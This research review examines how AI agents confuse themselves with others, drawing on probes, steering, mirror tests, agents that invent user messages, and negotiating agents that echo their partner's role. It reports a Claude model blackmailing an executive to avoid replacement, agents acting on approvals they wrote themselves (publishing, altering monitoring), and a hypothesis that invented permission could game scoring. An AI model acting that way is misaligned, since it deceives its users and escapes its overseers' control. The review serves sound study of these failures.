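To state the result generally, let π be the agent's current policy, *a* an action and *s* a situation. Let *G*(π) be the policy obtained by looking only at the games that π wins:

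*G*(π)(*a* | *s*) = P(*a* | *s*, success).

The incoherence of π is the difference between these two policies, added up over all situations:

κ(π) = Σₛ KL(*G*(π)(· | *s*) ‖ π(· | *s*)).

κ is zero when knowing that the agent will win reveals nothing more about its next move. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly replacing π with *G*(π) leads to an optimal policy in the limit, and that κ falls to zero. The proof covers games with finitely many situations and actions, a fixed length and a single win-or-lose reward at the end. It also requires the starting policy to give every action a nonzero probability.

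Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy for auto-suggestive delusion in a game where the model has to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code stay the same in every game, and the last five change at random. A small model first learned from experts who knew the whole code and always opened the lock, so it learned to expect success after setting the last five switches, even though it could only guess at them. They then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked. The gap between its forecasts of success and the actual results fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero is a perfect match.

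However, the model opened the lock in 17.1% of games after retraining, compared with 16.3% before. Retraining corrected its expectations but didn't give it the missing digits or teach it to search for them effectively. Learning from experts was still useful, because a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

To study predictor-policy incoherence, Douglas and colleagues trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it predict the moves of a winning player. When it went first against a random opponent, it averaged 0.71, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of training on its own games, it averaged 0.83. Its incoherence when going first fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. But it makes the experiment weak evidence that lower incoherence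 caused the better play, since the extra training could have improved play in other ways.

### Learning from a better-informed teacher

Ortega and colleagues proposed a different remedy, *counterfactual teaching*. The model picks its own action, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then says what they would have done. Training adjusts the model towards the expert's answer. In the box game, the expert would name box 2 half the time after the model had picked box 1, so the model would learn that its own pick is not evidence. Recorded demonstrations can't provide this training because they don't show what would have happened after a different action.

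On-policy self-distillation, a popular way of training language models, uses a similar arrangement. The model attempts a problem. A copy of it that has seen the solution then gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the attempt, and training moves the model towards those probabilities (Robert and Qader, 2026, *One Symptom, Three Levers*).

The copy has more information than the model but no more skill. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the informed copy could correctly complete 77% of a small model's failed attempts, while the model itself could complete 37%. When the copy was given an unrelated solution, it completed only 32%. The paper proves that the model can at best learn the average of what its teacher would recommend across everything the teacher might have known.

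That average can be useless. In an example from *PAST* (2026), the task is to write a string of identical binary digits. Suppose there are ten. The model at first chooses each digit at random, so it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given the last digit of the model's attempt and recommends that digit at every position. A teacher that followed its own advice would always succeed. But the model doesn't have the last digit in advance, so from its position each recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it learns nothing. The model could succeed by repeating its own first digit, but the teacher never needs to do that.

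Experts who already know the answer don't demonstrate how to act without knowing it. For example, an expert who knows where the prize is has no reason to look for a clue or express doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty in a model's reasoning, and that this may lead to confident wrong answers.

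To measure the effect of losing these expressions, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) trained four models on their own solutions with the expressions suppressed. All four did worse on a mathematics competition, and the strongest model fell from 50% to 30%. The competition has only 30 questions, and two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points, according to Robert and Qader. The 20-point drop is therefore more convincing than the other three, which ranged from about 7 to 13 points.

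### How far does reinforcement learning help?

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own actions, but it scores the results and doesn't require an informed expert for the model to imitate. Experiments with language models suggest that it reduces some errors of this kind, though few of these experiments isolate either fault.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models make more mistakes after seeing mistakes in their own earlier answers. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with sets in which a chosen share were wrong. A new answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

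The more errors the earlier answers contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long conversations better, but even those with more than 200 billion parameters did worse after errors. The models may have inferred that the agent answering was one that gets sums wrong. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the models drift towards a personality that makes errors. This is not a pure case of auto-suggestive delusion, because the list supplied every fact the models needed.

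Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them approach each turn independently. Removing the earlier history reduced the effect in models that don't reason first, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain the Qwen3 results.

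*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) avoids this difficulty by inserting errors into a model's unfinished reasoning. Success rates fell substantially in every model tested except DeepSeek R1, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning. Deleted history can't explain R1's recovery. But the success rate of QwQ, another model trained this way, did fall, so reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee the ability to recover.

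Supervised training on artificial errors seems to be a poor substitute for training a model on its own actions. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to detect and correct mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The models improved little, and often repeated their own mistakes even after detecting them. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to differences between the inserted mistakes and the models' own.

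*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the slot machines. Models chose among ten buttons with uncertain payoffs after reading a record of earlier choices, in which one button might appear up to 100 times in a row. Gemma2 2B chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, while the much larger Gemma2 27B did so 14% of the time. Auto-suggestive delusion shouldn't disappear as models get larger, so some of the smaller model's copying probably has another cause.

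Reinforcement learning reduced the small model's copying from 70% to 35% when the record contained at most ten repetitions. With many repetitions, copying remained common. Schmied and colleagues also trained the small model to imitate a standard algorithm for this game, and it did about as well as the algorithm. This fits the analysis by Ortega and colleagues, because the algorithm uses only past choices and payoffs, all of which are in the records.

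The evidence on predictor-policy incoherence is less direct. Trying a new button helps only if later choices use the result, so we would expect a model that predicts poor later choices to explore too little. Gemma2 27B tried only about 65% of the ten buttons in 50 turns. Reinforcement learning raised the share of buttons that the 2B model tried by 12 percentage points, but the model still explored too little.

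But a model can explore too little for other reasons. Schmied and colleagues also had the 27B model work out which button the standard algorithm would choose. It was right 87% of the time, but even when it was right, it usually pressed the best button it had already tried. Reinforcement learning also raised the 2B model's average result at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. None of these tests measured incoherence, so the case that reinforcement learning removes it from language models still rests mainly on the theorem and the small games. The models are also small or more than a year old, so these effects may differ in size in current systems.

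Removing the two faults makes a model better at pursuing goals, which isn't always desirable. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could preserve them by choosing training data that leaves a powerful simulated agent mistaken about what it can achieve. Later reinforcement learning would tend to undo this, because it rewards the model for acting on what it can actually do.

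## Do trained networks represent themselves and others separately?

A search tree has explicit labels for its players, but in a trained network, researchers have to look for any such labels in the internal activity and then test whether they affect what the network does.

### Probes and steering

A network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are the network's *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from them. Let *x* be the activations at one layer, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. The probe estimates

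P(fact) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples and leave the network itself unchanged. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. A position on a chessboard limits what the opponent can sensibly play, so a probe might learn to predict the opponent's move even if the network doesn't use such a prediction to choose its own. As a partial check, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights, which shows how well the probe can predict the move without anything the network learned in training.

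To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change its activations and see how the output changes. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a chosen direction *v* to the activations *x*, giving *x* + α*v*. In *activation patching*, they replace some of the activations with those the network produced for a slightly different input. A large change can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, so a strong effect from steering is good but imperfect evidence about how the network normally works.

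### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move in a single pass, with no code that simulates an opponent.

The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, the player moves a knight to a square where a pawn captures it, then checkmates with a rook. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the two moves that follow.

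A probe identified with 92% accuracy where the player's follow-up move would land, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights. The network also uses this information. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time. Patching the follow-up move's destination in a later layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares reduced them by only 0.55 on average.

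They also found a component that carries information from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square. One number in this component controls the transfer, and setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

The evidence that the network simulates the opponent's reply is weaker. Patching the reply's squares had much less effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move any worse. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that probes could read the opponent's replies from the activations, but patching showed no significant direct role for a reply that landed on a square of its own. Patching can miss effects spread across many parts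 of a network.

The follow-up move is usually good only because of the reply before it, so the network's choice probably depends on that reply in some way. If the network computes the reply, this is the clearest known case of a network learning to simulate a decision without carrying it out.

Cruz also found signs that the network compares different lines of play, as a tree search does. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, disrupting the follow-up to one often made the network more likely to choose the other. The network seems to look ahead as far as the seventh move in a sequence, which is the player's fourth, though probes read such distant moves much less accurately.

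However, the system's design makes it much easier for the network to keep the players apart. Its input marks each piece as the player's or the opponent's, and the board is always turned to face the player whose move it is. Ordinary code also sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. Moving an opponent's piece is illegal, so the network couldn't play the opponent's reply even if the simulation did leak. Chess therefore doesn't show that training alone would prevent outward leakage. A chat model has no such protection, because the assistant could write anything a user might write.

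The network can also look ahead correctly and then play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed each layer's activations directly into the output stage to see which move they would produce. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer's activations produced the correct move but the final output was wrong. Probes could still read the follow-up move in these puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

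Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced a correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Before steering, the simulation had too little influence on the action, which is the opposite problem to leakage. A correct simulation inside a network is therefore a poor guide to what the network will do.

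### What a character believes and what is true

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for separate representations of beliefs in two small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They paired each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk," and used probes to predict from the model's activations whether the statement was true and whether the main character believed it.

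The researchers probed Mistral's attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information between tokens. Many heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance at indicating whether Noor believed it, but a small group in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

The probes show that the model can separate a character's beliefs from the facts of the story. Zhu and colleagues treat the truth of the statement as the model's own belief, since the model has read the whole story. That may go too far, because a network could store the facts of a story without representing itself as the one who knows them.

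The models still made many mistakes when asked what a character believed. With two possible answers, Mistral was right 95% of the time when the character had seen the change and only 33% when the character had missed it. It was usually attributing its own information to the character, which is inward leakage. The researchers then steered the models in a direction that meant "the character believes this, but it is false":

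| Model | Accuracy when the character saw the change | Accuracy when the character missed it | Stories with both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |

Random directions made almost no difference, and nor did a direction that represented only "the character believes this". The steering helped Mistral distinguish the two versions of a story. DeepSeek got more false beliefs right but more true beliefs wrong, and it got both versions of a story right about as often as before. It seems to have become more likely to say that a character was mistaken, without getting better at recognising when that was true.

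The same direction also affected performance on related tasks. It raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting the actions of mistaken characters from 30% to 40%. When Mistral had to infer beliefs from actions, its accuracy rose from 22% to 38% for false beliefs but fell from 91% to 73% for true ones. The models therefore seem to reuse part of the same representation of belief across tasks.

### Present speaker and other speaker

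The model only reads Zhu and colleagues' stories, but in a chat it also writes one side of the conversation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, represents the emotions of both parties to a conversation. The paper does not claim that the model feels anything.

The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each emotion without naming it. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed some patterns that also appear in neutral text, which left one direction in activation space per emotion.

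In ordinary conversations, these directions tracked the current speaker's emotion. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, such as a user boasting about a reckless investment. Activity along the directions predicted the reply's emotions better at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply began (a correlation of 0.87), than at the end of the user's message (0.59).

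A direction taken from stories can't show whether the model represents the user's anger differently from the assistant's. The researchers therefore generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each of them an emotion at random. They computed separate directions according to whose emotion it was and whose turn it was:

| | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
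| During the human's turn | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| During the assistant's turn | Other speaker | Present speaker |

They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For a given emotion, the two present-speaker directions were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker directions. But the present-speaker directions were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker ones. The model thus represents an angry user during the user's turn much as it represents an angry assistant during the assistant's turn, but it represents an angry user differently once the assistant is replying.

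Right angles let a network store both speakers' emotions without mixing them up. Let *p* and *o* be directions of length 1 for the present speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger, and let the activations be *x* = *ap* + *bo*. A later layer that reads along *p* gets

*p* · *x* = *a* + *b*(*p* · *o*).

If the directions are at right angles, *p* · *o* is 0 and the reading is *a*, however angry the other speaker is. If they were the same, the reading would be *a* + *b*, and a calm assistant with a furious user would look the same as a furious assistant with a calm user. Training for self-other overlap, which makes a network's activity when processing itself more like its activity when processing another agent, would have to avoid this confusion.

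The researchers then replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and also presented the dialogues as stories the assistant was telling. Both changes produced directions very similar to the original ones. The separation therefore depends on whose turn it is, not on which party the model plays, so the user counts as the present speaker during the user's turn.

This separation is weaker than the one in a search tree, where the label "opponent" stays with one player throughout the game. The directions alone can't keep an assistant in its assigned role, so they don't protect against echoing, in which a language agent abandons its identity and mirrors its conversation partner. Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant representations specific to the assistant, but they can't rule them out.

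The separation also requires the model to identify the current speaker correctly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes and found that language models identify the speaker largely by the style of the text, even when its role label indicates someone else. The present-speaker and other-speaker directions may therefore also depend partly on style.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that stays attached to one character throughout a conversation. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned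 quirks of the generated dialogues.

The model may instead look up a character's emotion when the text makes it relevant. When a text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned one of them again, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in the later layers. This could keep a character consistent without any lasting state that a probe could detect.

### Does the model react to an emotion or adopt it?

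In an appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the two separate directions also have different effects on what the model writes. They sent the model only the greeting "Hi, Claude." and steered its reply. Steering towards fear in the present speaker produced a reply in which the assistant didn't know what to do and begged for help. Steering towards fear in the other speaker made the assistant tell the user that they were safe. Steering towards the other speaker's anger produced an apology, and steering towards their nervousness produced reassurance.

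In these examples, the user's supposed state shaped the reply without becoming the assistant's own, which is how agent modelling should work. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers published one reply per direction for 12 emotions and didn't score the replies. Several were incoherent or off topic. For example, the direction for surprise in the other speaker produced a welcome to a luxury car dealership.

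The directions also support this interpretation. An other-speaker direction is nearly at right angles to the present-speaker direction for the same emotion, but it overlaps somewhat with the directions for other emotions. The direction for the other speaker's anger is most similar to the present-speaker directions for sorry (0.355) and guilty (0.338). The direction for the other speaker's fear is most similar to the present-speaker direction for valiant (0.268), but it also overlaps with the one for fear (0.205). Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the overlap between the two fear directions may represent emotional contagion.

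The model's representation of a user's anger therefore seems to include part of the assistant's response to it. Unlike the INTERACT driving planner, the model has no finished forecast separate from its response, so the criterion for leakage is hard to apply. The overlap could also come from the dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them itself, and it may have followed the instructions better when the two assigned emotions made a plausible pair.

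Another experiment in the same study raises the possibility of real outward leakage. An AI assistant at a fictional company reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the assistant replaced. In this role, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. The steering directions came from the original stories and resemble the present-speaker directions more than the other-speaker ones.

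In a similar scenario, the "desperate" direction became much more active when the model read the executive's plea to keep the affair secret, and it was active again while the assistant planned the blackmail. The executive's desperation might therefore have made the assistant act more desperately. But the assistant's own situation also gave it a reason to act that way, and the researchers didn't try to separate the two possible causes. They could do so by rewriting the plea in a calm tone, without changing any facts, and measuring whether the assistant blackmailed less often.

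### Mirror tests

An agent with a body also has to work out which of the things it sees is itself. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Each model controlled a character in a simulated room and saw the room through the character's eyes, but couldn't see the character's colour directly. To succeed, the model had to find an unlabelled mirror, work out the character's colour and choose the cube that matched it.

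Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 90% of attempts, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71% and Ministral 3 14B in 10%. The reported margins of error suggest only about 20 attempts per model, but the gap between the best and the worst is far too large to be chance. Finding the mirror was not the main difficulty, since Gemma4 26B had it in view before its final choice in every attempt and still chose the wrong cube in 43% of them.

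Other versions of the test removed the mirror, gave the model a false statement about its colour, or put up to six other characters in the room. The other characters may be the same colour as the model's own, so the model has to determine which reflection moves when its character moves. Its input includes a record of its past actions, which provides the information it needs. A person's brain can use copies of its motor commands in a similar way.

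Weaker models often mistook their own reflection for another agent. They treated evidence about themselves as evidence about another agent, so this error is neither inward nor outward leakage. A planner that made this mistake would start predicting its own reflection's actions.

The models' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to whether they had used the mirror. The models often gave coherent first-person explanations when the mirror was missing or partly blocked. In 62% of attempts, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for itself before it had seen the mirror, although it usually went on to choose the right cube.

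These tests measure behaviour, so they can't show whether a model that passes represents itself separately from others. A model could also fail because it misjudged a colour or lost its way in the room. Probing a model's activations while it looks at its reflection could help distinguish these errors from a failure to recognise itself.

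## Why do language agents write the user's part or take on their partner's role?

In the mirror tests, weaker models often mistook their own reflection for another agent. Language agents can make a similar mistake with text by writing a message the user might have sent, then acting on it as if the user had sent it.

### Messages that the user never sent

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview a draft article and list its five worst typing errors. The agent found five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy" and published the draft with the errors still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it said Dwyer had written the message. It then corrected the errors and published the article again, so the mistake did no lasting harm. Dwyer had let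 the agent run commands without asking for permission, so no confirmation step could catch the invented instruction.

In a second case, Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to retry the missing routes. It then wrote the user's reply itself, which thanked Claude Code, commented on the best price, and said the user would check the Paris route by hand.

In April 2026, Young reported in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* that the agent had written itself messages labelled as coming from a human. It did this between checks while monitoring training runs unattended in a loop. Some of the messages told it to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Another user described a case from late March with Opus 4.6. The agent had asked whether to commit its work (save it to the project's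 history), and then received a notice that a background task had finished. It then wrote "Yes, please commit" and started to act on it before the user interrupted.

Dwyer collected further cases in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). One agent wrote an instruction to shut down a machine with an expensive AI chip, then attributed the instruction to its user. Another asked whether it should commit its progress and treated its own question as the user's approval.

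These are all user reports, not experiments. They are good evidence that something goes wrong, but they don't show how often, because nobody counted the sessions where nothing did. Dwyer also suspects that people notice only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports tests of the model, has a section on the broader problem of invented inputs. These inputs can be files or tool outputs as well as messages, so even a measured rate of invented inputs wouldn't show how often models invent instructions.

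Anthropic monitored most internal use of Claude Opus 4.8 and listed the worrying behaviours it found, including one that appeared in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. The list doesn't include invented user messages, though a review of the model's training found that it sometimes made up missing inputs instead of pointing out that they were missing. The assessment focuses on the model and doesn't cover changes in behaviour caused by apps such as Claude Code, so it could miss a fault that arises in the app.

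Anthropic has also changed Claude Code so that the notice of a finished background task states that no human has said anything, to keep the agent from acting on approvals it made up. The change fits the late March case, in which the agent invented an approval straight after such a notice.

### From prediction to permission

A language model can write the user's next message because it learned from text that contains both sides of many conversations. Developers often exclude user messages from the loss during chat training, but by then the model can already predict them. After a question such as "Want me to commit this?", the most likely continuation is the user's answer.

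Normally, the model ends its turn with a special token and the harness stops it there, but in these cases the text continued. The model probably didn't produce the real marker for a user's turn, because harnesses normally stop at that marker too. If the harness was working properly, the invented message was ordinary text inside the assistant's turn. Young's examples look like this, since they begin with the plain word "Human" and a colon.

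The model then has to mistake this text for the user's. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker partly by writing style, and that stating that a passage comes from the user can be enough to make a model treat it as the user's. An invented message that is written like a user's and labeled as one provides both cues.

The result resembles auto-suggestive delusion. The words "please deploy" are strong evidence that the user wants to deploy if the user wrote them, but no evidence if the model did. Suppose 5% of users who had just seen a list of five bad errors would want the draft published anyway. If the model writes the user's approval itself, the probability that the real user approves is still 5%.

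An agent that used this forecast properly would wait for an answer. An agent that samples a reply from the forecast and obeys it will publish the draft in about 5% of such conversations, each time with what looks like explicit permission. This is outward leakage, the same fault as in the car that sometimes enacted the decision it had simulated for another driver. It may be harder to catch in a language agent, because an instruction from the user normally settles whether a risk is acceptable. A cautious agent that would never have published the errors on its own might still publish them when told to.

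### Harness or model?

Dwyer at first blamed the harness software for labeling some of the model's own text as a user message. If so, the model correctly read a mislabeled record, which would explain its confidence that Dwyer had sent the instruction. Alternatively, the harness may label everything correctly, and the model may write the message in its own turn and then mistake it for the user's.

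A labelling fault in the harness should affect any model that runs in it, and should disappear when developers repair the software or run the same model in a different harness. A fault in the model should persist across harnesses and change when developers train a new version.

Users have also reported the failure in other harnesses, which suggests that the cause is not a fault in Claude Code alone. In May 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, described a case with Opus 4.7 in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. The agent had offered three options, A, B and C. A message choosing B then appeared, with a date and the labels that Cursor puts around real requests, and the agent responded as if the user had sent it. After Dwyer's April article, readers also described similar behaviour in other companies' products, including ChatGPT.

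Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. The editor sometimes told the model that its last reply had been interrupted and that it should continue, even though the reply was complete. The model also copied Cursor's request labels into its own answers, and because the software didn't mark these copies as plain text, they could pass for real user messages. When told to continue a finished reply, the model sometimes wrote the user's part. The staff later reported that updates had made the false interruption notices much less common, but that they were still tracking the invented user messages. Marking the copied labels as plain text might stop the software from displaying them as real messages, but it wouldn't stop the model from writing them.

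Some of the evidence fits either explanation. Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day in January and then not for months. A change to the software could explain that, but so could chance, if the fault is rare. Readers also noticed that the problem tended to appear when a conversation had almost filled the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. A model may lose track of speakers in very long inputs, but harnesses also shorten or summarise long histories, which could damage the speaker labels.

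Faults in a harness can be hard to find. From 26 March to 10 April 2026, Claude Code had a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. Anthropic traced it to an interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the programming interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The bug can't explain most of the invented messages, because it began after Dwyer's January cases and ended before Anthropic released Opus 4.7.

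Harnesses also make the user role less reliable by using it for their own messages, as Codex does when it describes the current folder. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes an alternative. From Opus 4.8 on, software using Anthropic's interface can add an instruction in the system role partway through a conversation, instead of presenting it as user text. Anthropic added this mainly to avoid reprocessing the earlier conversation, but it also gives developers less reason to write their own instructions as user messages.

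The exact token sequence the model received would settle most individual cases. If the invented message lies between the markers of an assistant turn, the harness labelled it correctly and the model misread it. Screenshots can't settle this because they show only how the harness displayed the conversation. The model's own account doesn't help either. In Dwyer's case, the agent insisted that the user had written the message. In the late March case, the agent agreed that the user hadn't as soon as the user said so. An assistant whose user has just challenged it could plausibly give either reply, whatever its input contained.

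The evidence so far suggests that the model and the harness are both at fault. The model can write the user's part and is sometimes likely to do so. The harness can make this more likely or fail to contain it.

### Could an invented approval serve as an excuse?

A commenter on Young's post raised the more worrying possibility that an agent might invent its user's permission to do whatever scores well. Suppose an agent would get a higher score by skipping a test that its user wants it to run. If it first writes a message in which the user allows it to skip the test, it can seem to follow instructions and still get the higher score. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this habit without the agent ever planning to deceive anyone. Invented approvals would only need to come before high scores now and then and be overlooked in the scoring.

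This hypothesis is untested, and the known cases can be explained without it. Most users say yes when an agent asks whether to commit finished work, so a model that only predicts users will mostly invent approvals. People are also more likely to report an invented approval that caused trouble than an invented refusal that had no consequences.

Researchers could test whether invented approvals serve as excuses by giving agents the same task in two versions, one that forbids a useful shortcut and one that allows it. If they do, they should be more common when the shortcut is forbidden. Researchers would also have to count invented refusals, because a simulated user has more reason to mention the shortcut when there is a rule against it. An increase in approvals without a matching increase in refusals would be much harder to explain as ordinary prediction.

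### Taking on the partner's role

In echoing, an agent keeps to its own turn but writes as though it were the other party. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce studied this in *Echoing* (2025) by having pairs of agents negotiate. In one example, an agent that was supposed to book a hotel room for a customer began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package. The real hotel agent accepted the package without correcting it.

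The main experiments covered hotel bookings, car sales and business supply purchases. Each agent had private instructions, private tools and its own measure of success, and the two exchanged only ordinary messages. The customer was one of 22 models or model settings, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and the seller was one of three. These 66 pairings and a separate set of medical consultations produced more than 2,500 conversations.

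GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether either agent had switched identity. People checked 150 of these judgements and agreed with 91.1%. This is accurate enough to establish the large differences between models, but the lowest rates are uncertain because about one judgement in 11 is wrong.

| Customer model | Share of conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the type of deal |
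| GPT-4o | 58% in car sales, 25% in hotel booking, 17% in supply purchases |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the type of deal |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the type of deal |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |

These models are all more than a year old, so current rates may be quite different. Skill alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the small Llama model echoed far less than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning before answering made little difference. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and results were almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

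Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem either. The most explicit version told the customer agent that it represented only the customer and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two-thirds of conversations. As with Zhang's game characters, a model that can state what its role requires may not keep to it.

Echoing usually began late, at turn 7.6 on average, and became more likely as conversations went on. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the model loses track of its original instructions as the text grows. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it typically began when the parties were close to a deal. Buyers and sellers write similar confirmations and thanks when closing a deal, which could make it easier for the model to slip from one role into the other. Lengthening the negotiation without bringing the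 deal closer would help separate the two explanations. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom echoed, but when they did, it was around the third or fourth turn, so echoing doesn't require a long conversation.

Ordinary measures of success would not detect echoing. Across the study, 93.2% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, such as a booking or a sale. The researchers looked for echoing only in these conversations, so every case they found had counted as a success. A customer's agent can complete a booking while arguing for the hotel, and the customer may pay too much for the room.

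### Mirroring the partner or returning to habit?

The name "echoing" suggests that the agent picks up its partner's identity, which would be outward leakage. But companies train chat models to serve customers, so a model playing a customer may instead be gradually returning to its usual role. Since its partner is a seller, this would look the same as taking on the partner's identity. It would be closer to inward leakage, because the model's trained habits would be distorting the part it plays.

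Some evidence is consistent with agents reverting to the roles most familiar from their training. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that customer agents took on their partner's role more often than seller agents did, and they suggest that training data may favour business roles. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o, told to play a user with a question, usually answered the question itself. But the comparison between customers and sellers is uneven because the two roles used different sets of models. GPT-5, which seldom took on its partner's role, was one of only three seller models, while the customer models included Gemini 2.5 Flash.

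Most models never echoed in the medical consultations, and the Gemini models did so in only 15–18% of conversations. A simple return to habit doesn't easily explain this, because a doctor is also an expert who helps people, so a model playing a patient should be prone to taking on the doctor's role. The researchers think the clear difference in authority between doctors and patients may keep the roles apart. But Llama 3.1 8B echoed more in consultations (30%) than in sales (11.5%), so this difference doesn't protect every model.

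A conversation between two customer agents could distinguish between the explanations. If each agent mirrors its partner, both should keep talking like customers. If they return to habit, one or both should start offering service. The researchers didn't examine the models' internal activity, which might also show whether a customer agent that starts to sound like a seller is using its representation of the seller.

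### Declaring a role at every turn

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested a remedy in which each agent had to fill in two fields at every turn, first a short description of its own role and then its message. The software passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to about 9% across 24 settings of the GPT and Claude Sonnet models.

The 9% excludes the Gemini models, which had trouble combining tools with structured replies, so it shouldn't be compared with the roughly 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 already had echoing rates of 13% or below without the declarations, so most of the improvement probably came from models such as GPT-4o, which had echoed in 58% of car sales.

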